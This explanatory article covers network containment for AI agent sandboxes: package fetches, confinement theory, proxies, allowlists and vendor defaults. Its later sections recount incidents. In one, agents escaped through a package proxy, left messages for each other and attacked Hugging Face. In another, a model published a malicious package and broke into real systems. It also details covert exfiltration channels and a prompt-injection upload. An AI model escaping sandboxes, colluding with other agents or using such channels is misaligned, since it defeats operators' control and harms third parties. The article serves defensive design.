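# One-way and filtered data paths for AI agent sandboxes that need packages, datasets and tools

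## What a contained agent needs from outside, and what counts as a channel

An AI agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", according to a definition by the programmer Simon Willison that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts. A tool is a program that the agent's language model can call, for example to write a file, search the web or run a shell command. On each turn of the loop, the model names a tool, other software runs it, and the result is added to the text that the model reads before it chooses again. In programming and data analysis, many of these tool calls run code that nobody has read beforehand.

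Operators therefore often give an agent a sandbox, a confined computing environment in which it runs code, cut off from other systems except by chosen paths. But most tasks need something from outside the sandbox, called a dependency. A statistical analysis needs numerical libraries, a training job needs a dataset and perhaps a model file, and an agent that hits an obscure error needs documentation. Most software dependencies come as packages, bundles of code that developers publish through a registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Agents also have their own kind of dependency, skills, which are written descriptions of how to do something and may bring third-party programs with them. Marketplaces offer over a million skills, according to Pirch and colleagues, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones.

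Agents ordinarily fetch packages, datasets and tools over an internet connection, which carries data both ways. An operator who wants to avoid or restrict that connection has several options. The simplest is to install everything before the task begins. A filtering proxy is a server that forwards only the requests its rules allow, and a mirror is a copy of a registry held inside the boundary and filled in advance. A data diode is hardware that can physically carry data in only one direction. A guard inspects each item passing between two networks and passes, changes or blocks it by fixed rules. Judging any of these options requires knowing what a fetch involves, including the parts the user doesn't see.

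### Installing one package

Suppose an agent uses pip, Python's standard package installer, to request a single package from PyPI over an unrestricted connection. The request produces the following messages.

| Step | What leaves the sandbox | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The registry's host name, in a query to a name server | The registry's numeric address |
| Connection set-up | The sandbox's network address and a proposal for encryption | The registry's certificate and its choice of settings |
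| Index request | The name of the package, with a description of the requesting machine | A list of the files available for that package |
| Metadata request, where the registry offers it | The address of one file's metadata | The package's version and its own dependencies |
| Download request | The address of the chosen file, then acknowledgments as the data arrives | The file |

The Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API* specifies that the installer requests a page whose address ends in the package's name. The reply lists each file with its download address, and usually with its size, the Python versions it supports and one or more hashes (short fingerprints computed from the file's contents). The installer picks a file from the list. If that file is on a different server from the index, the installer repeats the lookup and connection set-up. Each dependency of the package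 sets off its own round of requests, so one install command can produce many requests.

The description of the machine is sent in a header called the User-Agent. It includes the versions of Python and several system libraries, and a guess at whether the request comes from an automated build. A developer posting as cosmicexplorer on the Python community's forum complains in a draft standard, the *pre-PEP*, that users are largely unaware of this and cannot opt out. The Python Software Foundation's *Privacy Notice* lists IP addresses and the User-Agent among the data PyPI may collect. None of this is sinister, but a plain download reveals to the registry who asked, from what sort of machine, for what, and when.

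When downloaded code first runs depends on which type of file pip picks. Some files are wheels, prebuilt archives that pip only has to unpack. *Python Package Installation Attacks*, from the security company Veracode, describes them as renamed zip files. Installing a wheel runs none of its code, which runs only when a program loads the package. Other files are source distributions, which pip must first build. According to the pip documentation's *Build System Interface*, pip creates a temporary environment, makes further requests to fetch any packages the build requires, and then runs a build backend, a program that the package's own configuration selects. Pip may call this backend to learn the package's version and dependencies, and calls it again to produce the wheel. So a stranger's code can run before pip has finished working out what to install, even if only one of the dependencies is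 a source-only package.

According to the pip documentation's *Secure installs*, a default install makes no checks against remote tampering and "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". Users can set pip to refuse source distributions and to require downloads to match locally stored hashes. The registry's own hash catches a corrupted download but offers little protection against tampering, because it comes from the same remote source as the file.

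The table lists only what an unmodified installer sends. Once downloaded code is running, it can send whatever the connection allows.

### Inward, outward, sideways

Malicious or misleading content can cause harm when it enters the sandbox. A tampered package is the obvious example, but a document can be harmful too, because the agent may act on instructions in it. Pirch and colleagues tested four widely used agents, and all four put trusted and untrusted data into the same model context.

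Outbound channels can cause harm by letting secrets leave the sandbox or by letting the agent act on systems that belong to someone else. The second harm is possible even if the sandbox contains no secrets.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a guide to linking networks of different sensitivity, sorts threats in much this way. It lists malicious content passing to the more trusted side, data leaking to the less trusted side, and a combination of the two, in which an attacker sends in malicious software that sends data back out along the return path (any way for information to travel from the protected side to the outside). The package install fits the combined case, so an operator who worries only about leaks still has to consider what comes in.

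Information can also move sideways, between sandboxes that should be separate but share a service. If two agents use the same caching proxy (a server that fetches packages on request and keeps a copy), what the first agent fetched may change what the second observes, without any information passing between them across the outer boundary. This matters to an operator who keeps different customers' data apart, or who uses one agent to check another and relies on their independence.

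### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) addresses the outward direction. It imagines a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on private data. Designers already knew how to stop the service from reading files it had no right to, but it could still pass the data it had properly received to the program's owner, generally without leaving any sign. The confinement problem is how to constrain a program so that it cannot do this. In an agent sandbox, the operator takes the customer's place, and the untrusted program is everything that runs inside, including the agent's own scripts and the installed packages.

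Lampson's examples range from obvious to obscure. The service could keep the data in its own memory until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file its owner can read, or send a message to another of the owner's programs. It could encode information in the bill for its work, which the owner has to see. It could open and close files so that another program can read a stream of bits by checking whether the files are locked. It could also vary its load on the machine while a second program measures the changes in system speed. This last channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but coding methods can make it reliable as long as the load has some effect on the speed.

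He sorted the channels into three kinds. Storage channels use something that the confined program can write and an unconfined one can later read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are supposed to carry information but can carry more than they should. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, were not intended to carry information.

A package request is the same kind of channel as the bill. It has to reach the registry and has a legitimate purpose, but its details can carry extra information. The term "covert channel" has since broadened to mean any way of passing information through something not meant to carry it, including the choice of one file over another in an otherwise legitimate request.

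Lampson's remedies start from a confined program that keeps no memory between calls. Total isolation, which bars the program from calling any other, is sufficient, but he thought it "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. His next rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call another program that is either trusted or also confined. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the customer, not the confined program, determines what goes into them. He admitted that enforcing this could be very burdensome and that a customer might settle for limiting a channel's capacity. He also doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing storage and legitimate channels reduces efficiency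 only a little, while closing covert ones seems to impose an unreasonable performance penalty.

### Secrecy and integrity

Confinement, as Lampson defined it, protects secrets. A service can also harm its customer by not performing as advertised, but Lampson set that problem aside because he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. Two formal models from the same decade each address one of these problems.

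The Bell–LaPadula model, which Bell (1974) refined for the US Air Force in *Secure Computer Systems*, protects secrecy. A program may read only material at or below its own secrecy level and write only at or above it, so information never moves to a lower level. Kenneth Biba's model, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), protects integrity by reversing these rules. A program may read only material at least as trustworthy as itself and modify only material no more trustworthy than itself.

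An agent sandbox usually wants both, and the two collide. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, writes the combined rules with a secrecy label λ and an integrity label ω for each program s and each object o:

- s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o) and ω(s) ≤ ω(o);
- s may write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o) and ω(s) ≥ ω(o).

Suppose a sandbox has high secrecy and high integrity, while a public registry, where almost anyone can publish, has low levels of both. The sandbox cannot read from the registry because the integrity condition fails, and it cannot write to the registry because the secrecy condition fails. Applied strictly, the two models together therefore forbid the package install.

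So an operator who imports anything has to relax a rule, for example by accepting a lower integrity label for the sandbox. Biba described a version of his model, the low-water mark policy, in which a program's integrity falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Under this policy, an agent that installs an unexamined public package drops to the package's level, and more trusted systems should trust its results no more than they trust the package. The rule also applies to an agent that interferes with other people's systems, provided those systems have a higher integrity label than the agent.

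The other way is to raise the package's label before it enters, which requires a trusted intermediary to examine it. The models allow this only as an exception. Bell exempted "trustworthy" programs from the rule against writing down, provided someone had first shown that they would not leak. Sandhu mentions a sanitising process between a high and a low level as a case outside the normal framework. A guard is such an intermediary, and its security depends on how well it examines what passes through, because the formal rules provide no further protection at that point. Sandhu also places covert channels outside the scope of both models.

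### Four kinds of boundary

People use "air-gapped", "one-way" and "isolated" loosely, and the differences matter here.

The glossary of CISA (2020), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines an air gap as separating two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical one. AKIT's *air gap (2)*, an Estonian glossary entry, adds that data crosses only manually, under human control. The wording is old enough to leave it unclear whether radio links are excluded. An email by Josefowitz (2022), *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, quotes a proposal by Ben Wilson, on a standards mailing list, to add "or wirelessly", and it seems right to read the definition that way. Information can still cross an air gap. If an agent writes out a list of the packages it wants and an employee takes the list to another machine, the agent has sent a message even though the gap is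 intact.

A one-way path is automated but carries data in only one direction, so not even a confirmation of receipt can go back. *Data Diode*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes an appliance that lets data travel only one way. A firewall that allows connections opened from inside and refuses those from outside is not a one-way path, because data can travel both ways once a connection is open.

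A filtered two-way path carries data in both directions through an operator-controlled component that restricts destinations, contents or both. The term covers both a path that admits only three fixed messages and one that admits anything addressed to a few thousand websites.

An open connection carries data both ways with no such component. The package install above used one.

### A "read-only" download service

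If a service hands out files but accepts no uploads, its operator may well describe it as one-way.

A read-only service is not on a one-way path, because it does nothing until it receives a request, and the agent chooses the name in that request. If the service offers n files, one choice can convey up to log₂ n bits to whoever sees the request, which is 10 bits for 1,024 files. The timing of requests can convey more. "Read-only" means only that the agent can't change anything at the far end, which can still learn from the requests. If a component on the sandbox's side checks requests before they leave, the service is on a filtered two-way path. If the only restraint is the far end's refusal of uploads, the connection is open.

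A real one-way path can offer nearly the same convenience, but the operator has to guess what the agent will need and send the files across before anyone asks for them. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* pairs hardware that physically cannot send anything back with software that replicates databases and imitates servers. The agent sends its request to the replica, which responds without passing the request on. This is close to Lampson's masking, since the operator decides in advance what crosses the boundary and the agent's later choices do not affect it.

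From inside the sandbox, a caching proxy can look identical to a replica, because the agent types the same command and receives the same file. But when the proxy has no copy of the file, it forwards the request, which reveals the agent's choice to the outside. Under the transitivity rule, the proxy must be either confined or trusted, because a confined program calls it. Even a replica that never forwards requests leaves a channel open between sandboxes if several of them use it.

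## Preinstalled packages, allowlists and caching proxies

The common arrangements differ mainly in how much traffic can leave the sandbox once the agent starts work. In the most closed, the operator starts each sandbox from an image (a ready-made copy of a file system) that already contains every dependency. Some operators instead let scripts install the dependencies over the internet, then disconnect the sandbox before the agent takes over. A caching proxy lets the agent request packages as it works. An allowlist gives the agent live access to listed destinations and blocks all others.

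All of these approaches have to allow for the agent's language model, which usually runs on another company's servers and must receive the result of every tool call. If the loop that calls the model runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox needs no connection to the model. If the loop runs inside, the sandbox must be able to reach the model provider's address. Docker's documentation for its agent sandboxes, *Policies*, describes a "Locked Down" setting that blocks even model providers until the user allows them.

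### Everything in the image

Reflection, an AI company, trained its Beam model on more than 100 million attempts at tasks. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), each task image contains an operating system, programming tools, the task's source code and the packages it needs. Some tasks also need supporting programs, which come in separate images. The host machine fetches these images and attaches them read-only, so the sandbox needs neither network access nor registry credentials to get them.

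While the agent runs, no package request crosses the boundary. However, Reflection loads images lazily to start sandboxes faster, so the host fetches parts of an image only when a program reads them. What the agent reads can therefore affect what the host requests from the image registry. This creates a narrow covert channel, which an operator can close by loading the whole image before the agent starts.

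A preinstalled package can still be malicious, though it has no connection over which to send anything out. An image can also contain things the operator never meant to supply. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), another technical report from November, describes training agents in 147 environments and auditing what they did. In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from one public collection, the finished solution was still in the version history inside the sandbox. The team rebuilt each repository so that agents could not reach anything later than the task's starting point.

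The main drawback of preinstalling packages is that someone has to foresee what the agent will need. If a library is missing, the agent has to manage without it or write a substitute. Images also go out of date, and each security fix requires a rebuild. Reflection reduces storage and data transfer by sharing common layers between images and putting the source code, which changes often, on top.

### Online for set-up, offline for the agent

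According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, set-up scripts can use the network to install dependencies when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in the company's cloud. The agent then works offline unless the user enables access, so by default its commands can send nothing over the network. OpenAI makes any secrets the user configures available during set-up and removes them before the agent starts.

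This protects well against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file redirect an agent. No agent is running during set-up, and an agent redirected afterwards has no connection to misuse. It protects less well against malicious packages, because building a source package runs its author's code, and here that happens while the sandbox is online and the secrets are present.

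The disconnection also has to be complete, because the agent could use any connection left open from set-up to reach the outside network. Zarov and colleagues run set-up under one network policy and switch to a stricter one before the agent's first command. The call that switches policies returns only after the new policy is in force and the proxy has closed every connection opened under the old one, including those still waiting for a reply.

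### A caching proxy for registries

A caching proxy lets the agent install a package during a task. Reflection's network policy can send package requests to internal mirrors or to selected snapshots (mirrors frozen at a stated date), and a shared service in each cluster of machines caches web traffic. Requests that an internal copy can satisfy are not sent to outside services, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that some traffic still reaches them.

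Therefore, only requests for files that the cache lacks go out while the agent runs, but anything that anyone has published on the registry can come in.

The agent can send requests to the proxy, which has an internet connection the agent lacks. A flaw in how the proxy handles unusual requests can give the agent general internet access, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package proxy in 2026. A complete mirror needs no internet connection while the agent works, but someone has to keep it current.

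### An allowlist of live destinations

Users who turn on internet access for Codex in the cloud can choose a preset allowlist called "Common dependencies". OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the preset's roughly 70 domains. Most belong to registries and software projects, but the list also includes github.com, google.com and azure.com. The numeric addresses of outside services change, as Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, so allowlists normally consist of domain names.

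While the agent runs, data crosses in both directions between the sandbox and every site on the allowlist. Rules that cover only host names restrict which sites the agent can reach, but not what it can send to them. Sites that host other people's material are the hardest to judge. Docker warns that allowing github.com allows any content on it, including anything its users have posted.

Zarov and colleagues removed later versions from the repositories in one set of coding tasks, but in 24 of 66 sessions, agents in training fetched the repository or the relevant code change from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest. Blocking GitHub would not always have been enough, because the public registry for the Go programming language also serves later versions of the same projects, as well as copies of them under other owners' names.

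The team therefore wrote its rules for each task. For the Go tasks, the rules that block the task's own project and its copies come before the rule that allows the registry. Machine-learning tasks can download packages and models but not datasets from Hugging Face, a large public collection of models and datasets. A package snapshot that predates the solution would have a similar effect.

### One request through a filtering proxy

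Suppose an agent asks pip for a package and a filtering proxy stands between the sandbox and the internet.

The proxy can enforce its rules only if the sandbox has no other way out. On Linux, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs sandboxed commands in a network space with no outside connection and points programs to a proxy on the user's machine. According to Anthropic's documentation, programs that ignore this setting, including most database drivers, can't connect at all. Reflection avoids this problem by attaching a component to each sandbox that processes the network packets it sends and opens a separate outside connection for traffic the policy allows. This component is separate from the software that isolates the sandbox, so Reflection can change one without the other. Zarov and colleagues also keep all network rules outside the sandbox, because their agents have administrator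 rights inside it and could rewrite almost any file.

A sandbox that makes its own DNS lookups can send data out even if it can open no other connection, because the sender can put the data in the name being looked up. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends limiting lookups to trusted name servers. Claude Code's proxy looks up a name only after checking that it matches the allowlist.

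Looking up names outside the sandbox also lets the proxy check the resulting addresses, since a permitted name could point to a machine on the operator's own network. Claude Code refuses a name that resolves only to local addresses, such as those of the user's own machine, but a permitted name can still lead to a private office network. The network proxy that Codex offers on a user's machine also blocks private networks unless the user makes an exception. OpenAI calls this check "best-effort" because the address behind a name can change after the check. It advises users who expect hostile name servers to add a control at a lower level of the network.

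The proxy then applies its policy, which in Zarov and colleagues' system is an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and method. The path is the part of the address after the host name, and the method is the kind of request, such as GET for reading or POST for sending. If no rule in the policy matches, the proxy tries ready-made rules for common registries and refuses anything still unmatched. In Codex, the order of the rules doesn't matter because a rule that denies a host always overrides one that allows it.

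Codex in the cloud can also restrict requests to GET and two similar methods. This stops ordinary uploads, but *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server can store data from a GET request, for instance from the address. An address with 200 freely chosen characters from an alphabet of 64 can carry 200 × log₂ 64 = 1,200 bits, while a request for one of 1,024 known files can carry only 10. Accepting only the exact paths of known packages therefore reduces this channel far more than restricting the method does.

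Encryption hides everything in a request except, usually, the host name, so a proxy that enforces rules on path and method has to end the encrypted connection itself and open a second one to the registry. This works only if the sandbox trusts certificates that the operator issues. Reflection installed its own certificate authority where the operating system and programming languages look for trusted authorities, and configured common package managers to use it. Programs with their own lists of trusted authorities took extra work, and those that accept only one particular certificate remain incompatible.

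Claude Code's proxy does not inspect encrypted traffic by default. It relies on the host name that the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts outside the allowlist. Users who need a stronger guarantee have to supply their own proxy that inspects the traffic.

Finally, the proxy records its decision. Reflection attaches the sandbox's identity to each permitted connection, so the shared service can log requests by sandbox. When the proxy used by Zarov and colleagues refuses a request, it returns an error with the reason, so pip fails immediately instead of hanging. The same proxy has an audit mode that logs what a policy would refuse without refusing it, which is useful for finding out what a task needs before turning the policy on.

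### Defaults in three coding agents

Most users never write a policy, so the makers' defaults matter a good deal. The table gives them as the documentation stood in 2026.

| Agent | What the agent's commands can reach by default | What the network limit does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, on the user's machine | Any host, because the sandbox is off; with the sandbox on, no host without approval | Built-in web tools, tool servers and hooks |
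| Codex, on the user's machine | Nothing | The built-in web search |
| Codex, in OpenAI's cloud | Nothing | Set-up scripts |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list of registries | Tool servers and set-up steps |

In September 2026, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's page, *智能体互联网访问*, still listed the same defaults for Codex in the cloud. When its sandbox is off, Claude Code relies on permission rules and on asking the user. Even if the user turns the sandbox on, Claude Code by default runs commands without it when a required component is missing.

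The last column is easy to overlook. Tool servers are separate programs that give an agent extra abilities, generally through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In both Claude Code and Copilot they run outside the network limit, so an agent that cannot reach a site from its shell may still reach it through a tool. Codex's web search searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, but the agent still chooses the query. GitHub says that sophisticated attacks may bypass its firewall and that users should not consider it a comprehensive security solution.

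### An allowlist entry as a grant of capability

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes which containment measures worked and which failed in the company's own agents. One failure involved Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a program called a hypervisor keeps separate from the real one. The virtual machine could reach only approved addresses, including Anthropic's API, which Cowork can't work without.

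That interface also accepts file uploads for any customer's account. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on its allowlist. Anthropic wrote that the data was exfiltrated even though the sandbox "worked perfectly."

Anthropic concluded that each entry on its allowlist grants access to every function that anyone can reach at that address. It had mistakenly treated entries as destinations that Claude could safely contact. The point applies with more force to the preset lists above. An operator who adds github.com so that an agent can download code also allows everything else GitHub lets a visitor do, including publishing if the visitor has an account.

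Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy that reads traffic to the company's interface and passes only requests carrying a token issued to that virtual machine, so requests with anyone else's credentials fail. The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because, on the server, a Cowork request looks like any other customer's. This is a weak place for a control by the standard of Zarov and colleagues, who trust nothing inside the sandbox. The control works only if the agent can't take over the part of the virtual machine where the proxy runs.

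Anthropic also advises suspicion of custom components, because its hypervisor and other standard isolation tools had been dependable while the proxy it wrote itself failed. The advice is sensible, but this case supports it only weakly. The mistake was in the proxy's rule, and the fix was another custom proxy. Any proxy that checked only the host name would have allowed the same upload, even one that had been in use for years.

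Kim and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that a fixed allowlist is "either insecure or too restrictive" because whether a request is safe depends on what the agent has already read. Their shell, FlowSh, gives each file and website a secrecy label and an integrity label, and updates a running command's labels as the command reads from them, much as in Biba's low-water mark policy. In their example policy, a command that has read both confidential and untrusted material needs the user's approval to contact a site that isn't entitled to the confidential material.

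One evaluation compared FlowSh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office tasks, FlowSh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. When nobody was available to approve actions, none of the prompt-injection attacks succeeded. However, FlowSh gives a whole site a single label, so it can't distinguish one GitHub project from another. The sample configuration also trusts package registries, so it would treat a malicious package from one as trusted.

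### The case for imperfect limits

The best evidence for network limits is an exercise in which apparently nothing stopped data from leaving. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also asked it to send the user's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic argues that defences in the model could not have helped, because the instruction came from the user and there was nothing unusual to detect. A rule that blocked the outgoing request whatever the intent, or kept the credentials out of reach, would have helped.

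All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't give a general success rate for such attacks, but it does show that a model can comply almost every time when a request looks ordinary. Asking the user for approval is also a weak safeguard, since users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A proxy that refuses unlisted destinations would have stopped all 24, provided the outside address was not on the list.

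Restricting network access takes little effort by comparison. Common tools such as npm, git and pip can work through a proxy, and the major coding agents already include one or can switch the network off. Restrictions can even save effort. When Anthropic added a sandbox that denied network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84% because Claude Code no longer had to ask about every command. NVIDIA's security team puts control of outgoing connections first among the measures it considers mandatory, because it prevents data theft and remote control of the machine unless the attacker has a further exploit.

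This is a convincing argument against leaving the connection open, but its strength depends on what the filter has to stop. Filtering blocks a careless script or an attempt to send a stolen credential to an unknown server. An agent that looks for ways around the filter is harder to stop. Zarov and colleagues design for such an agent by assuming that the model will use any capability its environment exposes. In 25 environments, they saw agents probe the platform itself, for example by trying to kill the program that ran their commands, but they found no case in which an agent obtained credentials.

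## How agents at OpenAI reached the internet through a package proxy in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install packages through a service on OpenAI's internal network, and they got out through it. Most of the public detail comes from the technical report that OpenAI released in August 2026.

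### The intended design

OpenAI ran its training and evaluation tasks in containers, a light form of isolation in which programs share the host machine's operating system. Each run had its own container, with tools such as a shell and Python. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container. Some tasks were supposed to run with no internet access or tools, while others allowed limited browsing or package installation.

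The packages came from JFrog Artifactory, a commercial program that OpenAI ran on its own machines. OpenAI wanted sandboxes to use this service instead of contacting public registries, partly for security and partly to make installs more reliable. The service was a caching proxy that could fetch material from outside on request, though OpenAI calls it an internal mirror. Many tasks logged in to it with the same credentials. Some tasks could also read web content through a separate service called WebCache, under centrally enforced rules.

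Little about this setup was unusual. Reflection's sandboxes also get packages from internal copies and a shared cache. The difference was the task OpenAI gave its agents. In ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the incident, a model has to attack a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block such work, to measure the models' full ability. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, and a research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and never intended to release it.

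Agents used previously unknown flaws in the package service to reach the internet.

### Ten weeks of warnings

The first known attempt on the service came in early May, about ten weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | In a training run, an agent that could not open the files its task needed tried to break into the package service and failed | None reported |
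| May 12–13 | An agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file; others found such notes and began leaving their own | None reported |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the service | An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access at around this time |
| June 26–27 | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service; a monitoring tool reported scanning of the internal network | Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
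| July 4–5 | The agents' traffic made the service unavailable; responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 6–7 | A rebuilt service came online | OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new tasks, restricted requests, reported the flaw to JFrog and resumed cyber evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service and set up a new message board | None reported |
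| July 11–13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems | None reported |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity connected with the package service | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI told Hugging Face, blocked ExploitGym and cut network access |
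| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly |

The June alert looks like the best missed opportunity. The responders had already worked out that agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and to reach other systems, but the evaluation continued. A week later, OpenAI handled the break-in much as it might have handled any compromised server, by fixing the flaw it had found, rebuilding the machine and resuming work. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Agents reached an outside website less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

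OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, though OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened. The June alert also showed that somebody has to act on a warning. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

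### A package service is an internet connection

OpenAI's design was meant to let sandboxes install packages without having internet access. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, this required the package service to be either confined or trusted. The service was connected to the internet and therefore not confined, so the sandbox's isolation depended on the service having no flaw that an agent could find and use. OpenAI fixed one such flaw in early July, and agents found another within days.

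On July 9 an agent took over the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, and the agent went through the package service instead. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access is not enough when a sandbox can reach shared services that provide an indirect route to the internet.

The failure also weakens the case for relying on standard components, which Anthropic recommended after its own custom proxy let files out of Claude Cowork. Artifactory is an established commercial product, but it was built to distribute software to a company's own developers and systems, not to contain a client that spends days looking for a way through.

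### A service for reading packages can carry messages

The sandboxes were also supposed to be separate from one another. The agents' credentials for downloading packages also let them store files, and through May and June the agents used this access to leave notes. This made the package service a storage channel, in Lampson's terms, and required no flaw in the software.

After the shared credentials were removed, agents found another way in July to leave messages on the rebuilt service, using only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. As they understand it, Artifactory is not explicitly built to hide one user's activity from another. Agents could therefore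 see, even before any of them left a message, that others were installing packages.

Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading and describe them as often unreliable, so their finer categories are less certain than the overall scale.

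Agents are harder to contain when they can communicate. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,200 isolated agents independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out. On average, about one agent escapes. If the agents share a message board, one agent's discovery can let them all escape, and the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. The agents at OpenAI also divided up the work. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and together they reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues believe none could have reached alone.

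Material that agents left on the service could remain there after their run ended. On July 19, agents running a different model regained administrator access with the help of material from earlier runs that was still in the cache. Rebuilding a server also does not remove habits that a model has learned in training. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were available. During one of the training runs behind that model, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more frequent.

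### What OpenAI changed

On July 20 OpenAI blocked its research sandboxes from using Artifactory, and it later removed the service from that environment. It also required every task there to run in a small virtual machine, which has its own operating system and so isolates the agent from the host more strongly than a container does. At first OpenAI denied these machines all outbound access.

The longer-term plan puts high-risk tasks behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network rules. The refused connection on July 9 is some evidence that an outer layer can keep working after an inner one has failed.

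OpenAI no longer lets high-risk tasks reach the internet, either directly or through another service. If a workflow needs outside material, these tasks may use a service that supplies cached internet content. Other research tasks may also use this service, and OpenAI can let them fetch live pages case by case. OpenAI does not name a separate replacement for package installation.

The cached service could be a weak point in the plan. If it only serves copies that OpenAI collected earlier, it resembles a mirror. If it can also fetch live pages for other users, high-risk tasks again depend on one service's software to keep them off the internet. On May 26, agents with permission to use its predecessor, WebCache, wrote to Hugging Face through it, using credentials that other people had accidentally made public. OpenAI says that it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its sandboxes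 can still reach, which should reduce this risk if done thoroughly. A data diode would physically prevent requests from going out, but it would not stop agents inside from leaving notes for one another.

### Anthropic's open connections

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs for signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents this search found, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and had come to light in August.

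Claude did not have to get past a barrier to reach the internet in any of the four incidents. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the test environments, which were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access. Neither company noticed the mistake until Anthropic investigated, about six months after the earliest incident.

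In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real PyPI package registry while trying to solve an exercise about a fictional company. Fifteen systems installed and ran the package, which was available for about an hour before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to examine them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, which Claude used to get into the vendor's live database.

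The sandbox held nothing worth stealing, so a filter that checked only for leaked secrets would have missed the danger. A proxy that allowed only downloads of known packages would have blocked both the upload and Claude's access to the email provider it used to register an account.

Anthropic at first regarded these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it encountered was simulated. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards continuing and its behaviour as reckless.

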